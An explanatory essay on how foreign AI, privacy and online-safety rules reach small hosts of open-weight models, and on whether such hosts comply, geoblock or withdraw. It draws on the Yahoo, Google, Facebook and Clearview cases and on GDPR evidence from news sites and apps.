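# Extraterritorial liability and whether small developers withdraw from hosting open AI models

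## How a foreign rule reaches a small model host, and what the host can do

Extraterritorial liability is legal responsibility that a state places on people or firms outside its borders, usually because their conduct has effects inside them. A website can have effects wherever people can open it, so the internet made this fairly specialised legal problem common. The European Union and the United Kingdom, among others, now apply AI or online-safety rules to providers anywhere in the world whose services reach their residents. A large company can treat complying with such a rule as a cost of selling abroad. Someone who gives AI models away from a rented server, with no lawyer and no income from the country imposing the rule, may find it simpler to block that country's residents or stop hosting altogether. There is little direct evidence of how often small hosts do this. Most of the available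 evidence comes from related cases involving hobby forums, news sites, image-sharing sites and the licences of large developers.

### Open-weight models and their hosts

An AI model is in practice a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model does something useful. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Publishing the weights is close to irreversible. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on the documents that accompany such models, assumes that nobody controls access or monitors use centrally. As users fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes), pass it on and release it again, the documentation gets lost or becomes outdated.

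A model host is a person or organisation that makes models available to others online. The simplest kind is a repository, where people store and download weights. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the largest, and Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, counted just over three million models on it. A community site such as Civitai, which specialises in image generators, adds example pictures, tags and comments to the uploads. Other hosts keep the weights on their own servers and run the models for customers, who send a request and get back a result. A lone developer who has no site and publishes on somebody else's platform is also a host.

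Real hosts combine these functions. Hugging Face also has discussion pages and trains its own models, such as SmolLM, as *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) notes. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) describes widgets that let visitors generate images directly on Hugging Face's model pages, and "Spaces", small hosted apps through which many small developers offer image generators to the public.

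This mixing of functions matters because different rules apply to each one. Online-safety law applies to material that users upload and show to one another, so it most affects the community site, and a repository to the extent that it carries uploads and discussion. AI law applies to whoever develops a model or offers a system built on it. A lone developer can owe documentation under the EU AI Act if the model is general-purpose (able to do a wide range of tasks), though free, open-source releases are partly exempt. A service that runs models may have to label their output as artificial. Copyright law can apply to all of them, since models tend to memorise parts of their training data and can reproduce them. Gorwa and Veale (2023) make this point central to *Moderating model marketplaces*.

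It is often unclear who is responsible for which duty. Gorwa and Veale thought that neither platform law nor AI law covered hosting platforms. The AI Act has since filled part of that gap for people who upload models, but less clearly for hosts. *Adoption of Watermarking* suggests that Hugging Face might count as both supplier and operator of some systems whose models it does not control, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think a platform might face legal risk from its users' non-compliance. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace the difficulty to the number of separate parties who build, adapt and deploy a single model. A small host may therefore have to spend money just to find out which duties it has.

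### The power to declare, to judge and to enforce

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into separate powers. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes the definitions from the Restatement, an influential American summary of the law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to particular persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law to them, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance with it.

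A state has wide power to prescribe rules. It needs a "genuine connection" with whatever it regulates, but the provider need not be present there. The Restatement's section on effects, reprinted in the open casebook H2O, accepts jurisdiction over conduct that has "a substantial effect" within the state's territory. Ryngaert complains that the drafters left "genuine connection" undefined, and doubts that every territorial link is strong enough to qualify. His example is a foreign transaction whose only tie to the United States is that a bank there cleared the dollars. Similarly, there is no settled answer on whether a few hundred downloads of a free model amount to a substantial effect.

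A small host also cannot count on international law to weigh its burden against the regulator's interest. Ryngaert finds too little state practice to support a customary rule that jurisdiction must be reasonable, and the EU's Court of Justice declined to do any such balancing in the 1988 *Wood Pulp* case. He does think general principles such as proportionality and non-intervention could limit jurisdiction in some of the same ways.

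A state's power to enforce its rules abroad is far narrower than its power to make rules that apply there. A regulator cannot send officers to collect a fine in another country without that country's consent, and courts typically do not enforce the penal, tax or regulatory rules of other countries. So a rule can legally bind a foreign host even when the state that made it has no way to collect a fine. The state's ability to collect depends on whether the host keeps money, staff or customers in its territory, or relies on companies that do.

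### A site that residents can open, and a site aimed at them

A legislature that wants to regulate foreign websites has to decide which ones its rule covers. It can cover any site that residents can open (an accessibility trigger) or only services aimed at them (a targeting test). European courts have used both.

In 2010 the Court of Justice decided two joined disputes between consumers and traders they had found online. Mr Pammer, who lived in Austria, had booked a freighter voyage with a German company, and Mr Heller, who lived in Germany, had booked rooms at the Hotel Alpenhof in Austria. A consumer could rely on the courts of his own country only if the trader had "directed" its business there. The judgment, available free on the case-law database BAILII, requires evidence that the trader meant to do business with consumers in that country. It is not enough that they can access the site,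 and an email address does not count as evidence. Naming the country as a market, or paying a search engine to bring in its residents, would be clear evidence. Other features may count in combination, such as a telephone number with an international code, a choice of foreign languages or currencies, testimonials from foreign customers, or a neutral domain such as .com.

The test concerned consumer contracts, but it gives some idea of how a model host would fare under a similar test. A free, English-language repository run from Ohio, with no prices in euros, would have a decent argument that it doesn't target anyone in Europe. A .com address and a page of testimonials from Dutch users would weaken that argument.

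The Court took the opposite approach to copyright. In *Hejduk v EnergieAgentur* (2015), which concerned photographs on a German organisation's website, it held that an Austrian court could hear the claim because the site was accessible in Austria. A commentary from Wolters Kluwer recounts that the Advocate General had proposed ways to limit the consequences, which the judges did not adopt. They did, however, limit the remedy, so a court whose jurisdiction rests on accessibility may rule only on the damage in its own country.

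The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* combines the approaches. Under section 4, a service on which users share content has links with the United Kingdom if it has a significant number of UK users, if they are one of its target markets, or if people there can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. The section gives no figure for a "significant" number of users. A host can decide not to market itself in Britain, but it has much less control over how many British people visit or how a regulator will judge an upload. A host that never courted a country can stay outside a targeting test without doing anything, but the surest way to avoid an accessibility test is to make the service unavailable there.

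### The available responses

A host that learns of a foreign rule can comply locally, changing the service only for visitors from that country. To do this, it must be able to tell where visitors are, as well as meet the rule's demands. It can instead comply globally by changing the service for everyone, which avoids running two versions but applies one country's rule to all users. It can geoblock, refusing visitors whose internet address appears to be in the country. It can add a licence exclusion, a term that denies people or firms in a named territory the right to use a model they can still download. It can also remove the model, close the service, or ignore the rule. Geoblocking, licence exclusion, removal and closure all count as withdrawal if the host does them to avoid the rule.

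It can be hard to establish why a model was withdrawn. When the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, deprecated them on Hugging Face, their announcement said they were tidying up the range of models and getting "ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act" (quoted in Mojica-Hanke and colleagues). Nobody outside the company can tell how much the Act influenced the decision.

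A geoblock works best for a service that runs models, because its customers never hold the weights. On a repository, it stops direct downloads but doesn't affect copies hosted elsewhere. A lone developer doesn't control the platform's servers, so unless the platform offers a country setting, the developer can only exclude the country in the licence or remove the model. Licence exclusions are easy to write, but they mainly restrain people who read and respect licences.

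Hosts can also disable some functions and keep others. In 2022 a YouTuber, Yannic Kilcher, uploaded to Hugging Face a language model he had trained on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously abusive message board. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face's chief executive first proposed keeping the model up with more disclaimers but disabling the features that let visitors try it on the page or deploy it with one click. The staff later blocked access completely. No foreign regulator was involved, but the first proposal would be a natural response to a rule that applies only to running a model.

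### The Brussels effect and its conditions

The best-known theory of how firms respond to foreign rules predicts that they mostly comply, and often worldwide. Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gave that name to the EU's ability to set standards for global business without treaties or coercion. Her later article, *Exporting Standards* (2014), sets out five conditions:

- The jurisdiction has a large market that foreign firms want to sell into.
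- It has the regulatory capacity to write and enforce rules, including the power to impose costly sanctions.
- It prefers strict rules.
- It regulates targets that cannot move away, such as consumers, and not mobile ones such as capital.
- The firm's conduct or production is non-divisible: for legal, technical or economic reasons, keeping different standards in different markets is impossible or not worth it.

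Two of the conditions, the EU's preference for strict rules and its immobile consumers, are the same for every host, but the others depend on the firm. Bradford makes clear that market size matters only in proportion to what the firm sells there. The EU's directive on scrapping old vehicles changed Japanese and Korean cars but had little impact on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe. Her remark in a 2021 interview that few companies can afford not to trade in the EU was about global companies. The EU market gives a small host that earns nothing there as little reason to comply as it gave the American car makers, or less. The EU's regulatory capacity is also weaker in this case, because the threat of exclusion from the market does not deter a host that was thinking of leaving.

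Non-divisibility applies less consistently. Bradford's examples of divisible products include DVDs, whose region codes let distributors treat each territory separately, and a geoblock does much the same for a website at little expense. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that much of the EU's platform legislation would have little worldwide effect, partly because treating regions separately might be cheap. Model weights can't be divided this way. A rule about how a developer trained a model, such as a requirement to respect copyright, is difficult to satisfy for Europe alone because there was only one training run. The developer can still restrict where the model is distributed, so the choice narrows to meeting the rule for everybody or leaving Europe out.

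### A decision rule

In Bradford's account, a firm compares the value of market access with the cost of adjusting, then complies or gives up the market. For a small host, the comparison must also include the expected penalty for ignoring the rule and the cost of blocking users in the country. Let V be the host's yearly profit from the country, C the fixed yearly cost of compliance, p the yearly probability of a penalty, A the amount the regulator could actually collect, and B the yearly cost of blocking. Leaving aside what the host earns elsewhere, complying yields V − C, blocking yields −B, and ignoring the rule yields an expected V − pA.

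If the host stays in the country, it complies with the rule if C is smaller than pA and ignores it if pA is smaller. It stays if the smaller of the two is less than V + B, and blocks the country if it is more. Closing makes sense only if the rest of the world is worth less to the host than the cheapest alternative to closing would cost. A host that complies will do so globally if running two versions would cost more than it would lose in other countries by offering only the stricter version.

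The figures below are invented, and give both hosts the same compliance cost.

| Invented figures, dollars a year | Small host | Large host |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the country (V) | 500 | 5,000,000 |
| Fixed compliance cost (C) | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Probability of a penalty (p) | 10% | 50% |
| Amount collectable (A) | 60,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Cost of blocking (B) | 200 | 50,000 |
| Result of complying | −39,500 | 4,960,000 |
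| Result of blocking | −200 | −50,000 |
| Result of ignoring the rule | −5,500 | 0 |
| Result of ignoring it if A is zero | 500 | 5,000,000 |

The large host complies, which costs it less than 1 percent of its profit from the country. The same bill is eighty times the small host's profit there, so the small host blocks the country instead. Compliance would be the small host's best choice only if it cost less than $700 a year.

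If the regulator cannot collect, the small host's best response changes from blocking the country to ignoring the rule. Complying is not its best option in either case. If the government then orders internet providers to block the site, the host loses its $500 and little else. The large host would also do better by ignoring the rule, but only by $40,000, and a 0.4 percent chance of losing $10 million would cancel that gain. The regulator could also probably collect something from the large host, because a host that profits enough from a country to keep serving it usually has customers, bank accounts or staff that a regulator can reach.

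The main weakness of this calculation is that a small host can hardly estimate p. With $60,000 at stake, the invented small host should block once it estimates the yearly risk at more than about 1.2 percent. A person whose savings are at risk will probably block well below that threshold, because a one-in-ten chance of losing $60,000 feels worse than a $6,000 bill. Pressure can also come through a payment company or hosting platform that does have a presence in the country and would rather drop a small customer than argue with a regulator. A then includes the loss of that service, even if the host never pays the fine.

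## Yahoo and Google: how courts came to accept country-by-country blocking

A host can geoblock a country only if it can tell roughly where its visitors are. In 2000 Yahoo, then one of the world's largest websites, told a Paris court that it could not do this reliably. The court appointed experts, who disagreed with Yahoo. Geolocation (estimating a visitor's location, usually from an internet address) began as a legal remedy with their report.

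### Nazi memorabilia on an American website

Yahoo ran its main site, yahoo.com, from servers in California, while subsidiaries ran national versions, including a French one. Users of the main site were auctioning hundreds of Nazi objects, which was legal in the United States but a crime in France, where anyone could reach the site by typing its address. In April 2000 LICRA, a French anti-racism league, gave Yahoo eight days to stop the auctions, "at least on the French Territory". LICRA sued after five days, and UEJF, a union of Jewish students, joined the suit. The Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), the American appeal judgment that ended the affair, recounts these events in detail.

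On 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to prevent access from France to the Nazi auctions, and to pages that defended Nazism or denied its crimes. Yahoo objected that he had no jurisdiction, that the necessary technology did not exist, and that even if it did, the cost might endanger the company. Gomez rejected all three objections in November, in the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000). He agreed that the auction site as a whole was aimed at Americans, judging by its language, currency and delivery terms. But he found that Nazi objects could interest buyers anywhere, and that displaying them in France broke French law. Yahoo also knew that it had French visitors, because it was showing them advertisements in French. His reasoning rested mostly on the fact that people in France could access the site, with the advertisements as slight evidence that Yahoo was targeting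 them.

The experts were François Wallon, a computer expert at the Paris appeal court; Ben Laurie, from Britain; and Vinton Cerf, an American who had helped design the internet. The French association of access providers told them that 20.57 percent of connections used addresses that nobody could identify as French. A survey had found that 87 percent of home users connected through one of the association's members. From these figures, the experts settled on 70 percent as the share of French visitors Yahoo could recognise (the remaining 79 percent multiplied by 87 percent is about 69 percent).

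Most of the rest were hard to locate because of how they connected to the internet. AOL's French customers appeared to be in Virginia, and staff of large companies appeared wherever their private network joined the internet. Some people used "anonymizer" sites to hide their address. Two commercial location products that the experts examined could not place the AOL customers either. Two of the three experts therefore suggested asking such visitors to declare their nationality, which they thought would raise the share located to nearly 90 percent. The third doubted that so many people would answer truthfully. The panel also warned that the 70 percent figure might fall as more traffic took indirect routes and users grew more concerned about privacy.

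Gomez gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,000) a day. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the filter was to combine internet addresses, ten keywords and where visitors said they were. Vendors had developed much of this technology to sell advertising, and Yahoo already used it for that. Jack Goldsmith, an American law professor, welcomed the order in the Financial Times. In *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, he argued that a filter does not have to be perfect, because no border control is. The order penalised Yahoo only for material that its best efforts could have kept out of France.

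### Yahoo's change of policy and the American litigation

In early 2001 Yahoo banned items associated with hate groups from its auctions and classified advertisements for users everywhere. This mostly complied with the French orders worldwide, although an American judge later found *Mein Kampf* still on sale, along with stamps and coins bearing swastikas. Yahoo always denied that the orders had caused the change. The timing makes that hard to believe, although Yahoo had other reasons to act. *French Uphold Ruling Against Yahoo on Nazi Sites*, a New York Times report (Tagliabue, 2000), mentioned that eBay and other sites had removed objectionable goods after public criticism or legal threats. Yahoo's auctions already excluded drugs, human organs and live animals, so adding another prohibited category was probably easy.

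Yahoo had meanwhile sued the two French associations in California, asking for a declaration that the orders were unenforceable in the United States. Judge Jeremy Fogel granted it in November 2001 because he found that enforcement would violate the First Amendment. An appeal panel reversed him in 2004, holding that the California court had no jurisdiction over the associations. Eleven appeal judges then reheard the case and dismissed it in January 2006 by six votes to five. Three of the six found no jurisdiction. The other three agreed with the five in the minority that the court had jurisdiction, but considered the dispute too uncertain to decide.

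The Ninth Circuit therefore never decided whether the First Amendment prevents enforcement of an order like the French one. Judge William Fletcher, who wrote the lead opinion, stressed that the orders concerned only users in France. He thought Yahoo might be claiming a constitutional right to show French people things that French law forbids them to see, and he was unsure that such a right exists. Had the orders required Yahoo to block Americans, he wrote, it would have been "a different and much easier case". The court was firmer about the financial penalty, and eight judges joined a passage saying that it was "extremely unlikely" to be enforced in the United States because American courts generally do not collect foreign fines.

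The French court imposed no penalty on Yahoo, and the associations said they would not ask for one while the company kept to its new policy. A separate French prosecution of Yahoo and its president, Timothy Koogle, ended in acquittals.

Yahoo also weakened its lawsuit by insisting that it had acted voluntarily. It told the judges that the orders were not stopping it from doing anything it wanted to do, and Fletcher replied that, if so, it had suffered little hardship. A host that withdraws from a country and then wants an American court to protect it would do better to admit that it withdrew because of the foreign rule.

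### Google and the Canadian order

The French orders applied only to users in France, but seventeen years later Canada's Supreme Court approved one that applied everywhere. Equustek, which made networking devices, had accused Datalink of selling counterfeits of its product. According to Conflict of Laws' *Worldwide Removal Order Upheld Against Google*, Datalink ignored orders from British Columbia courts, cut its ties with the province and went on selling from an unknown location. Equustek asked Google for help, although Google had no part in the dispute. Google removed the individual pages that Equustek listed, but the sales continued, a process that Sookman (2017) calls "whac-a-mole" in *Worldwide de-indexing order against Google upheld by Supreme Court of Canada*. Google refused to remove the websites entirely, and in 2014 a British Columbia judge ordered it to remove them from its results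 worldwide.

The Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two in June 2017. It reasoned that the internet's "natural habitat is global" (quoted in Gowling WLG, *Supreme Court of Canada upholds global injunction*) and that an injunction had to reach as far as the harm did. *SCC Upholds Worldwide Ban on Certain Search Results* (Torys, 2017) explains that freedom of expression counted for little because the websites were already in breach of several court orders. The case for a worldwide order was unusually strong because the seller had disobeyed every court that tried to stop it and nobody knew where it was.

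Three weeks later Google sued Equustek in California, much as Yahoo had sued LICRA. Equustek did not respond, according to IR Global's *Google v. Equustek; Jurisdiction over the global internet*. Judge Edward Davila blocked enforcement in the United States in November 2017 and made his ruling permanent in December. He relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for other people's content, so he did not need to decide the First Amendment question. Google then asked the British Columbia court to lift its order. The court refused in 2018 because nothing in American law prohibited Google from removing the websites. The order remained unenforceable in the United States but still bound Google in Canada, where the company did business.

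### Google and the right to be forgotten

Since 2014 people in the EU have been able to ask a search engine to remove, or "delist", certain links from the results of a search for their name. In May 2015 CNIL, the French data-protection authority, told Google to delist links on every version of its search engine. Google delisted them only on the versions for EU countries. After CNIL's deadline, it also offered to hide the links on all versions from people whose IP address appeared to be in the complainant's country. CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016.

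Google appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. While the case was pending, Google redesigned its search engine so that a visitor's apparent location determined which national results they saw, whatever web address they typed.

In September 2019 the CJEU (2019) decided that EU law did not require worldwide delisting. It accepted that removing the links everywhere would protect people best, and that EU legislators could impose such a duty. But many other countries do not recognise a right to delisting, or weigh privacy against access to information differently, and nothing in the legislation suggested that the EU had meant the right to apply outside its borders. Google had to delist links throughout the EU, not only in the complainant's country. Its measures had to stop people who searched from within the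 EU from reaching the links or, "at the very least, seriously discourage" them. Like Gomez's standard in 2000, this allows for some users still reaching the links. The judges left the French court to decide whether Google's redesign met the standard.

The judgment also allows national authorities to order worldwide delisting, because EU law does not prohibit it, but they must first weigh privacy against freedom of information under their own country's standards. Zalnieriute (2020) contrasts this part of the judgment with the common view that the case was a win for Google, and in *Right to be forgotten* CNIL took it as confirmation that it had this power. Blocman (2020) reports in *Annulment of CNIL's demand that Google apply de-referencing* that the Conseil d'État nevertheless annulled the fine in March 2020, because no French legislation extended delisting beyond the EU and CNIL had not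 weighed the two interests. Collecting the fine abroad was never an issue, since Google had a subsidiary in France.

### A worldwide order against Facebook

Nine days after its ruling for Google, the Court of Justice showed how a national court might go further. In 2016 a Facebook user had shared an article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the Austrian Greens in parliament, and added insulting comments. Facebook refused to delete the post, which any user in the world could read. She went to the Commercial Court in Vienna, which ordered Facebook in December 2016 to stop distributing the post, according to Bar and Bench's *EU courts can order Facebook to delete illegal content globally*. Facebook disabled access to it in Austria. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's directive on electronic commerce permitted an order covering identical and equivalent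 posts, including outside Austria.

The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-18/18* (2019) held that the directive does not prevent an order from having worldwide effect, provided the national court takes international law into account. The Court of Justice did not order worldwide removal itself. The case also did not test enforcement outside the EU, because the defendant was Facebook's Irish company. Taken with the CNIL ruling, the judgment makes country-by-country blocking the usual remedy in Europe, but a host has no right to insist on it, because a national court can order wider removal if it finds the harm serious enough.

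### Small hosts and copied files

A small host could not have afforded these cases. Yahoo litigated in California for five years, and Google's dispute with CNIL lasted almost as long. But small hosts can still benefit from the outcomes, because geolocation is now an ordinary product and they can cite respectable authority for blocking a country. Ofcom, the British regulator, has since accepted geoblocks too.

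The blocks in these cases were narrower than the ones small hosts tend to consider. Gomez, CNIL and the Austrian court wanted particular listings, links or posts to disappear while the rest of the service stayed available. Someone has to find those items first, and the Paris experts acknowledged that Yahoo could not exclude Nazi objects that their sellers had not described as such. Refusing a whole country avoids that work and is cheaper for a host without moderators, but residents lose access to everything on the site, most of which may be legal.

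All the defendants also had a subsidiary or other business within reach of the authorities pursuing them. Goldsmith emphasised this in Yahoo's case, and argued that small providers "need not worry about complying with the laws of every nation". If so, a small American host with no business or assets in France can ignore a French order and rely on American courts, as the message board 4chan has done more recently. Yahoo's experience supports him on fines. But Goldsmith also noted that a state can instead regulate its own users, internet providers and financial intermediaries, so a host that depends on any of these is less safe than his conclusion suggests.

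Model weights fit the precedents less well than auctions or search results do. Google can check the visitor's location at every search, so a filter that catches 90 percent of French visitors blocks roughly 90 percent of French views. But if one person gets past the same filter and downloads model weights, that person can share a copy with everyone the filter blocked.

The host could reasonably reply that it no longer supplies anyone in France, which may be all the rule requires. A court more concerned with protecting a victim might find the block inadequate and follow the Canadian reasoning by ordering removal worldwide. But worldwide removal cannot recall existing copies either, so it would achieve less against a popular model than it did against Datalink's websites. Such an order would have the most effect if directed at a large repository or search engine, as when Equustek pursued Google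 after Datalink had disappeared. A lone developer could then lose worldwide distribution through a case to which they were not a party.

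## The GDPR: news sites that blocked Europe, apps that disappeared and fines that went unpaid

The French, Canadian and Austrian orders each named one large company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and covered thousands of foreign websites and apps, most of which had never been contacted by a European regulator. They all had to decide how to respond at about the same time, so their choices are some of the best evidence on withdrawal. But companies inside the EU had to comply from the same day, so it is hard to tell how much of what followed was due to the law's reach abroad.

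### Which foreign providers the GDPR covers

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to an organisation with no establishment in the EU if it handles personal data in connection with offering goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they pay, or with monitoring their behaviour there. The first test requires the organisation to target people in the EU, so it is not enough that they can open its website. The law's preamble explains this test in much the same terms as the Court of Justice used in the Hotel Alpenhof case.

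The monitoring test does not depend on whether the organisation wants European customers. A local newspaper in Virginia that never sought readers in Europe can still fall under it if the advertising software on its pages builds a profile of every visitor.

An organisation that meets either test must also appoint a representative in the EU under Article 27. Regulators and members of the public can then deal with the representative instead of the foreign organisation, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in a commentary on a Dutch fine. Public bodies are exempt. So is any organisation whose processing is occasional, involves no large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. An organisation is not exempt just because it is small or earns nothing. European regulators count processing as occasional only if it falls outside an organisation's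 regular activities, so a model repository that keeps user accounts all year would probably not qualify. Since Brexit, a host with British users may need a second representative in the UK.

The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger. A host with no revenue therefore faces the same maximum as a company with €500 million in revenue. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, so they would not fine a hobbyist €20 million, but a hobbyist reading about the law in 2018 could easily have missed that.

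### The news sites that blocked Europe

Publishers had two years to prepare for the GDPR, but many news sites still blocked European readers after it took effect. By August 2018, Joseph O'Connor, a self-described "rogue archivist", had counted 1,071 blocked sites, most of them American, according to TechRadar's *Over 1,000 US news sites still unavailable in EU following GDPR*. He started counting because he could not read local coverage of a fatal shooting at the Capital Gazette, a Maryland newspaper. Nieman Lab's *More than 1,000 U.S. News Sites Are Still Unavailable in Europe* reported that about a third of the 100 largest American newspapers were blocking Europe, including the Chicago Tribune, the Dallas Morning News and Newsday.

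The very largest outlets stayed open. Engadget's *Major US news sites are still blocking Europeans due to GDPR* (2018) lists the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN among the sites Europeans could read from the first day. Many of the sites that blocked Europeans belonged to chains that own local papers, such as Tronc, Lee Enterprises and GateHouse Media. A Lee spokesperson called its European traffic "de minimis" and said the company had no plans to comply, according to Fortune (2018).

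These publishers had more resources than a small model host. Newspaper chains have lawyers, and the Chicago Tribune is a large paper. But like a small host, they earned almost nothing from Europe, so even a modest compliance bill would have exceeded their profit there. The number of sites that blocked Europe exaggerates the number of decisions to block, because one head office could block dozens of papers at once. This also makes the count a poor guide to whether independent small publishers blocked more often than others.

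Many of the blocks lasted. A year after the GDPR took effect, the review site Top10VPN.com found that 42 percent of American news sites still blocked European visitors and another 9 percent offered them a limited service, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Over 40 per cent of US news sites are still blocked* (2019). The Chicago Tribune was still blocking them. The 42 percent is higher than Nieman Lab's figure of a third, but this does not show that blocking increased, because the two figures cover different groups of sites. Some publishers had told reporters in 2018 that they were working on a return, which may explain the limited services. A publisher that offers a limited service is complying locally, by keeping its European readers but dropping whatever is expensive to make lawful.

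Outside the news business, blocking seems to have been rare. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018), a study of why websites refuse visitors, compared the availability of 7,081 sites from three places in Europe before and after the law took effect. It found 74 that had worked before and no longer did. Of these, 40, or about 0.6 percent of the sample, displayed a message attributing the block to the GDPR. The researchers had assembled the sample for another project, and it does not represent the web as a whole, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.6 percent and a third. Local news sites use advertising trackers heavily and their readers mostly live nearby, so they had more to change to comply with the law, and less to lose by blocking Europe, than most other businesses.

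A model host would usually lose more by blocking Europe than a local newspaper would, because its users can be anywhere and, on a community site or repository, some of the best uploads may come from Europeans. The news sites are therefore better evidence of how easily a provider can leave a market it does not need than of how often model hosts will leave Europe.

### The apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked the availability of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, the main shop for Android apps, every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. Before the GDPR, about 100,000 apps left the store in a typical quarter. In the second quarter of 2018, 600,000 did. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017, and that number fell by nearly a third within a year. Most of the lost apps had few users, and together they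 accounted for about 3 percent of usage.

To tell whether the GDPR's reach abroad drove foreign developers out, it would help to compare them with developers the law did not affect, but Janßen and colleagues could not find such a group. They instead compared EU developers with those in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, using the minority of apps whose developers' location they knew. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of the EU apps disappeared. The averages for the other six countries ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. These similar rates could mean that the GDPR deterred developers outside the EU as much as those inside it, or equally that something unrelated to the GDPR was removing apps everywhere.

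Google's own policies may explain the loss of apps. Critics of the study point out that Google was removing neglected and low-quality apps from its store in this period, and that Apple's store had no comparable drop in 2018. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's policy changes came either well before the spike in exits or long after it. They add that apps requesting access to private information, such as contacts or location, were almost twice as likely to disappear within a quarter (29.7 percent, against 15.6 percent of other apps). But Google had also been penalising apps that requested private information without a valid privacy policy, which weakens this second reply. The lost apps had received fewer updates than the survivors, which could mean either that their developers would not pay for compliance or that Google was removing abandoned software.

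The study also found that the apps that vanished from the German version of the store had vanished from versions for countries outside the EU, which makes withdrawal from Europe a less convincing explanation. Google lets developers choose the countries in which they offer an app, so a developer in Korea who wanted only to escape European law could have removed the European countries and kept the rest. Some may not have thought of this, or may have given up on an app that was barely worth maintaining, but it is hard to believe that hundreds of thousands did so.

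The study's evidence on new apps is stronger. After the GDPR, the number of apps entering Google's store each quarter fell by 47.2 percent. Entry to Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018, which a clear-out at Google cannot explain. But this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and entry had started falling before the law took effect. The authors expected an early decline because developers knew the law was coming, but a maturing market would show a similar one.

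The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed. If the same is true of AI models, a rule that deters people from publishing obscure models will also prevent some that would have become popular.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. One respondent had "removed several small apps completely in order to minimize the risk", citing the unclear legal situation. Unlike the store data, the survey includes developers' own accounts of their motives. Their answers show that a data-protection rule can make small developers withdraw. But every respondent was German, so the survey doesn't show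 how a developer on another continent would react to the same rule.

### Small suppliers and small sites

Two other studies cover small businesses that stayed in the market. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites in many countries and recorded which outside companies supplied them with advertising, audience measurement and other technology. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep big suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Overall, both effects had faded by the end of 2018.

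*The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that 18 months after the GDPR took effect, the least popular tenth of sites had lost an average of 21 percent of their visits, compared with 9 percent for the most popular tenth. The authors suggest that people put up with consent notices on sites they value but leave sites they care less about.

Neither result isolates the effect of the law's reach abroad, because websites inside the EU also had to review their suppliers, and European visitors also saw consent notices on European sites. But the supplier study identifies a way a small company can lose a market without choosing to leave it, which is that websites worried about their own liability drop the suppliers they know least about. A business that runs open models on rented servers could lose European customers in the same way if they decide that a large cloud company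 is safer.

### Clearview AI and its unpaid fines

In 2018, apps disappeared and news sites blocked European readers before any European regulator had fined a foreign website under the GDPR. Regulators' later actions show how realistic the fear of fines was.

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied more than 60 billion photos from the internet and sells police forces a tool that searches them for a person's face. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it roughly €100 million in total. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has campaigned against Clearview, the company challenged none of these decisions and "is simply ignoring the EU authorities". Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations* gives a similar account but mentions payment "in limited cases".

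The largest of these fines that can be dated with confidence is the one the Dutch regulator imposed on Clearview in 2024. It was for €30.5 million and came with four orders carrying further penalties, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024).

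A company with an EU headquarters deals mainly with that country's regulator. Clearview has no European office, and Heise's *Clearview* explains that every national authority can therefore fine it separately for the people in that authority's territory. This exposes Clearview to more fines, but they are no easier to collect.

Regulators and campaigners have therefore turned to the people who run the company. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable. In October 2025 noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to bring criminal charges against Clearview and its executives. The executives could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. The Austrian regulator had ordered the company in 2023 to delete a complainant's data and appoint an EU representative, as EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023)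 records.

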